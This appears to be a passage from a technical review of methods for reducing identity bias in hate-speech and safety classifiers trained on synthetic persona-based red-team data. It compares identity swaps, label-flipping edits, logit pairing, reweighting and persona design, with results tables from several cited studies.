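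A newer paper, *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger effect. The researchers took 2,649 Dutch social media posts that mentioned a group, generated 15,000 to 49,000 swapped posts with each of four methods, and used them to train four versions of a Dutch language model. They then tested the models on very short phrases, each made of a word such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by one of 85 group terms.

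| | Before swaps | After swaps (four methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between terms, harmless phrases | 0.36 | 0.001–0.011 |
| Gap between terms, toxic phrases | 0.11 | 0.20–0.32 |
| Largest difference in flag rate between categories | 0.38 | 0.06–0.18 |

The models almost stopped treating groups differently on harmless phrases, but whether they flagged a toxic phrase depended more than before on whom it targeted. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps added noise. Another possibility is that the original model flagged nearly every toxic phrase, which left little room for differences between groups, and that the new models flag less overall.

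The results on ordinary posts fit that second explanation. The share of acceptable posts that the model misclassified fell from 28% to between 16% and 19%, but the share of offensive posts that it failed to label offensive rose from 9% to about 20%. There was no control model trained on extra data without swaps, so the larger training set could account for part of both changes.

#### An equal penalty for everyone

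Identity swaps can make a classifier treat all groups equally but still worse than people who don't mention a group. If we randomly replace "nurse" with one of ten occupations, including nurse, in the 2,000 harmful and 100 harmless prompts that contain "I'm a nurse", each occupation appears in about 200 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones. The likelihood ratio for "I'm a nurse" is still 20, and the other occupations, such as plumber and teacher, now have the same ratio.

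Random identity swaps would fix a training set in which nurses appear mainly in attacks and plumbers mainly in harmless prompts, but not one in which almost everyone who states a job is an attacker, because the swapped prompts still state a job.

#### What swaps leave untouched

A swap changes only the markers that the developer or the rewriting model recognises. Dialect and topic stay the same, as they do in swap tests, and in training they remain paired with the harmful label. Groups missing from the list of swapped terms gain almost nothing. For identity words that Garg and colleagues held out of training, swapped copies reduced the gap only from 0.091 to 0.087.

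Using a language model to make the swaps catches more markers but introduces other mistakes. In the Dutch study, one such method also changed first names, which can imply ethnicity, but it replaced a football club's colours with levels of education. Another treated a Dutch idiom about blackening someone's reputation as a reference to race and changed "black" to "white". When a swap produces nonsense, the developer trains the classifier on text that no user would write.

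### What developers report

OpenAI and Google have both described using synthetic examples to reduce identity bias in moderation systems. Neither account measures a shortcut about the speaker.

#### OpenAI's templates

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the system behind OpenAI's moderation service. Early versions classified the phrase "black women", on its own, as hateful with high confidence. They also flagged "all immigrants", which the researchers traced to a small imbalance in the training data, where 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase were harmful.

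To correct such errors, they wrote templates that call a subject selfish or foolish. With a demographic group as the subject, the sentence counted as hateful. With an object such as a black blanket, it counted as safe. After they added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, the system's average precision in finding hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. (This measure, AUPRC, summarises how many flags are correct as the threshold varies, and higher is better.)

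That result shows better hate detection but doesn't measure bias. In these templates, the group is what makes the sentence hateful. They teach a classifier that an insult alone isn't hate speech, but it needs harmless sentences about the same groups to learn that a group's name alone isn't hate speech. Markov and colleagues say they could not fully eliminate the bias, and that "gay" could still raise the score for hate and "her" the score for sexual content. The later audits of OpenAI's service still found gaps between groups.

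Adding 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic raised their hate score much further, to 0.843. They also generated a large set of examples and labelled each by what its prompt had asked for, as in ToxiGen, but training on this set made the system worse. They already had plenty of carefully labelled data, so noisy labels may do less damage to a developer starting with none.

#### Google's swaps

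*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the nearest thing to identity swaps on modern red-team data. Google trained this guardrail mainly on synthetic prompts, both adversarial and harmless, with 10,500 human-labelled training examples. A language model searched the examples for terms related to gender, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation or religion. For each term found, Google randomly picked another from the same category and had a language model rewrite the text to fit. People removed bad rewrites, and the rest kept their original labels.

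The report doesn't compare the model's bias with and without these swaps. It acknowledges that swapping identity groups may still change the labels, and attributes this largely to bias from pretraining. The swapped categories don't include occupation, although the published example of a training prompt begins with the user saying they work at a restaurant.

*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) generates its image training data from a list of features that includes target demographics such as gender and sexual orientation. This ensures that the groups appear in the data, but it prevents a shortcut only if each group appears equally often in harmful and harmless images.

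### Label-flipping edits

Developers can also edit a harmful example just enough to make it harmless, or the reverse, and train on both versions. The hope is that the classifier will concentrate on whatever changed. The danger is that what changed may be the identity, as these invented examples show:

| Edit | Before | After | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity swap | "I'm a Muslim. Which cleaning products should I never mix?" | "I'm a Methodist. Which cleaning products should I never mix?" | Stays harmless |
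| Flip by changing the group | "Women can't park." | "Beginners can't park." | Sexist to not sexist |
| Flip by changing the claim | "Women can't park." | "It's a myth that women can't park." | Sexist to not sexist |

Sen and colleagues tested how such edits affect false positives. They trained BERT and a simpler word-based classifier on original posts alone, and then on a mix of original and edited posts. For hate speech, expert annotators had made edits in both directions. For sexism, crowdworkers had only turned sexist posts into non-sexist ones, and these edits made up half of the non-sexist training examples.

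One test used real posts that contain identity words: 1,490 for hate speech and 2,224 for sexism. The other used HateCheck's short test sentences. The results for BERT were:

| Test | False positives, originals only | With edits | Missed harm, originals only | With edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, posts with identity words | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, posts with gendered words | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
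| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck sentences about women | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

BERT's misses fell in every test, but its false positives rose in three of the four, and the word-based classifier's rose in all four. On real posts, the edits made BERT better at telling harmful text from harmless text. For sexism, for example, the share of harmful posts it caught rose by 31 percentage points, while the share of harmless posts it flagged rose by 21. On the HateCheck sentences about women, the two shares rose by about the same amount, so the edited data only made BERT flag more sentences.

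The exception is hate speech on HateCheck, where both kinds of error fell sharply. Sen and colleagues found that the sentences only the version trained with edits got right included expressions of affection for minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". They suggest that the varied edits in the hate speech data taught BERT to recognise such cases.

#### Why this does not count against swaps

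The researchers separated edits that changed the identity word from edits that changed something else, such as adding a negation. On HateCheck, training on identity-word edits produced the highest false positive rates for both hate speech and sexism. This may be because such edits can strengthen the association between the identity word and the label. Suppose a gendered word appears in 80% of sexist posts and 40% of non-sexist ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. If the developer replaces half of the non-sexist posts with edits that delete the word, it appears in only 20% of them, and the ratio doubles to 4.

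An identity swap has the opposite effect, because it changes the identity and keeps the label. The study didn't test swaps, so its results are a warning only about edits in which identity decides the label.

The arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. On gendered posts from the same source as the training data, BERT's false positive rate was 21% with no edits, 29% with identity-word edits, 27% with edits that changed something else, and 25% with an equal mix of both kinds of edit. In the main sexism experiment, the edited training set also had a larger share of sexist posts (50%, compared with 44%), which would tend to increase flags of every kind.

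A developer of red-team data could make the same mistake by deleting "I'm a nurse" while turning an attack into a harmless request. Changing the request but keeping the persona produces the kind of matched pair that persona-balanced generation requires.

### Changing how the classifier trains

Adding identity-swapped examples encourages equal scores only indirectly. Two other methods use the swaps to change the classifier's training objective or which examples it learns most from.

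#### Logit pairing

A logit is the log-odds that a classifier computes before converting it into a score between 0 and 1. Counterfactual logit pairing, which Garg and colleagues adapted from research on adversarial attacks, adds a penalty to the training loss whenever an example and its swapped version have different logits:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x′*)|, summed over the training examples

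Here *g*(*x*) is the logit for the original text, *g*(*x′*) is the logit for a randomly chosen swap, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the Methodist's cleaning question scores 0.22 and the Muslim's 0.57, their logits are −1.27 and 0.28. With λ = 1, the penalty is 1.55. The ordinary loss for scoring the Muslim's harmless question at 0.57 is 0.84, so the penalty would strongly pull the two scores together during training.

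This table compares the methods Garg and colleagues tried. "Blindness" replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder. The last two columns show the average difference between groups, first in the share of harmless comments passed and then in the share of toxic comments caught.

| Method | Score gap, trained words | Score gap, held-out words | Group gap, harmless passed | Group gap, toxic caught |
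|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Overall AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But classifiers trained with stronger pairing caught fewer of the toxic comments that mention a group, and caught them less evenly across groups. With λ = 5, the classifier missed 83 such comments that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 were toxic because of the particular group they named, so training the classifier to ignore the group had removed real evidence of toxicity.

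Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments didn't avoid this. The classifier had learned to represent all the identity words almost identically, so it treated them alike in toxic comments too. This should matter less for a speaker's identity, which rarely affects whether a request is harmful. A developer could apply the penalty only to identity swaps in self-introductions, not to swaps of hate speech targets, though nobody seems to have tried this.

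Logit pairing also kept the shared score lower than blindness did. With λ = 5, "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.14 and "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.14, whereas both scored 0.61 under blindness. But the penalty only makes the scores equal, and the ordinary loss determines their level. If the training data contained self-introductions only in attacks, the scores could become equal and high. Logit pairing therefore needs harmless examples with personas just as much as ordinary swaps do.

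#### Reweighting and a small corrective model

Retraining a large guardrail is expensive, and customers who can only send it text and receive scores can't retrain it at all. Sturman and colleagues instead trained a random forest, a small model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to correct the scores of existing classifiers. It takes 34 scores from three classifiers as input.

They first trained a plain version and measured its average score for each group, separately for harmless and harmful texts. Then they added identity-swapped examples to the training data and drew extra examples from the groups with the worst results. For harmless texts, the probability of drawing from group *i* is

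*pᵢ* = exp(*β Lᵢ*) / Σ exp(*β Lⱼ*)

where *Lᵢ* is the group's average harm score and β controls how strongly the draw favours groups with high scores. If harmless texts average 0.16 for Methodists and 0.39 for Muslims, then with β = 1 about 56% of the extra examples are about Muslims. With β = 10, 91% are. For harmful texts, *Lᵢ* is one minus the average score, so the draw favours groups whose abuse the model underrates.

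After retraining, the variance between swapped versions of a text fell by 66% for hate scores and 62% for violence scores. The hate score for a request for advice to someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02, while the score for a request for a threatening letter to a Latino person rose from 0.11 to 0.94. That increase shows that the model didn't simply lower every score, which would also have reduced the variance. On the ordinary test set, AUPRC fell by only 1.8% for hate and 0.1% for violence.

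The weight on the extra harmless examples needs to be set carefully. In separate experiments that varied this weight, the variance for harmless texts rose about twentyfold at the lowest weight and fell by 30% at the highest. For harmful texts, the variance rose by at least 82% at every weight tested. The published results also don't separate the effect of reweighting from that of the swapped examples.

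The study is a partial precedent for persona-balanced generation because the team's prompt generator added personas to both harmful and harmless prompts. But the swaps changed the group a prompt was about, and the forest takes other classifiers' scores as input instead of the text. If all three classifiers' scores shift in response to a dialect or a stated job, the forest has little information to correct for that shift.

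### Removing demographic detail from personas

A developer could avoid much of the problem by leaving age, race and religion out of the personas, but the prompts would probably be less varied. *PersonaTeaming* introduced personas to explore a wider range of attack strategies, and its extended version reports that they raised attack success while keeping the prompts varied.

PersonaHate shows more directly how personas affect variety. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write about the same groups with and without personas, the average distance in meaning between texts was 0.58 with personas and 0.42 without, where 0 would mean identical. More distinct personas also tended to produce more distinct texts. But these personas contained opinions, jobs and life histories as well as demographics, so neither study shows how much variety would disappear if a developer removed only the demographics.

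Motives, expertise and circumstances such as working nights could replace some of the demographic detail in personas. But these also partly mark identity, and a classifier that penalised night workers would still be unfair to many nurses. Language models may also add demographic cues on their own when a persona has a name, a city or a hobby.

Leaving out demographics also means the training data can't correct a pretrained model's existing association between a group and crime. A classifier might miss attacks in dialects it has seen only in harmless text, although no study has measured this. Removing demographic detail therefore makes most sense for prompts where it has no purpose, and when the developer lacks the resources to write harmless counterparts.

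### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Most relevant result | Effect on missed harm | Tested on persona-conditioned data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-balanced generation | Higher AUC after balancing by target group (Hartvigsen and colleagues) | Not measured | Not for speakers; PersonaHate balanced only by target |
| Identity swaps | Almost no gap on harmless Dutch phrases (Bauer and colleagues) | Offensive posts not labelled as such rose from 9% to about 20% | No |
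| Label-flipping edits | More false positives in three of four BERT tests (Sen and colleagues) | Fell in all four | No |
| Logit pairing | Score gap cut from 0.140 to 0.007 with λ = 1 (Garg and colleagues) | Rose for comments that mention a group | No |
| Swaps with reweighting | Variance in hate scores cut by 66% (Sturman and colleagues) | AUPRC for hate fell by 1.8% | Partly, but not for speakers |
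| Removing demographic detail | None | Unknown | No |

Balanced personas and identity swaps correct different faults, so a developer could reasonably use both. Matched harmless prompts would stop self-introductions in general from predicting harm. Swapping the same identity into both halves of a pair would stop particular groups from predicting particular crimes. If the persona's dialect or choice of topic appears in both halves, its link to the harmful label also weakens, which swaps alone can't achieve. But a language model's imitation of a dialect may differ from how people speak it, so the harmless half should include text by real speakers.
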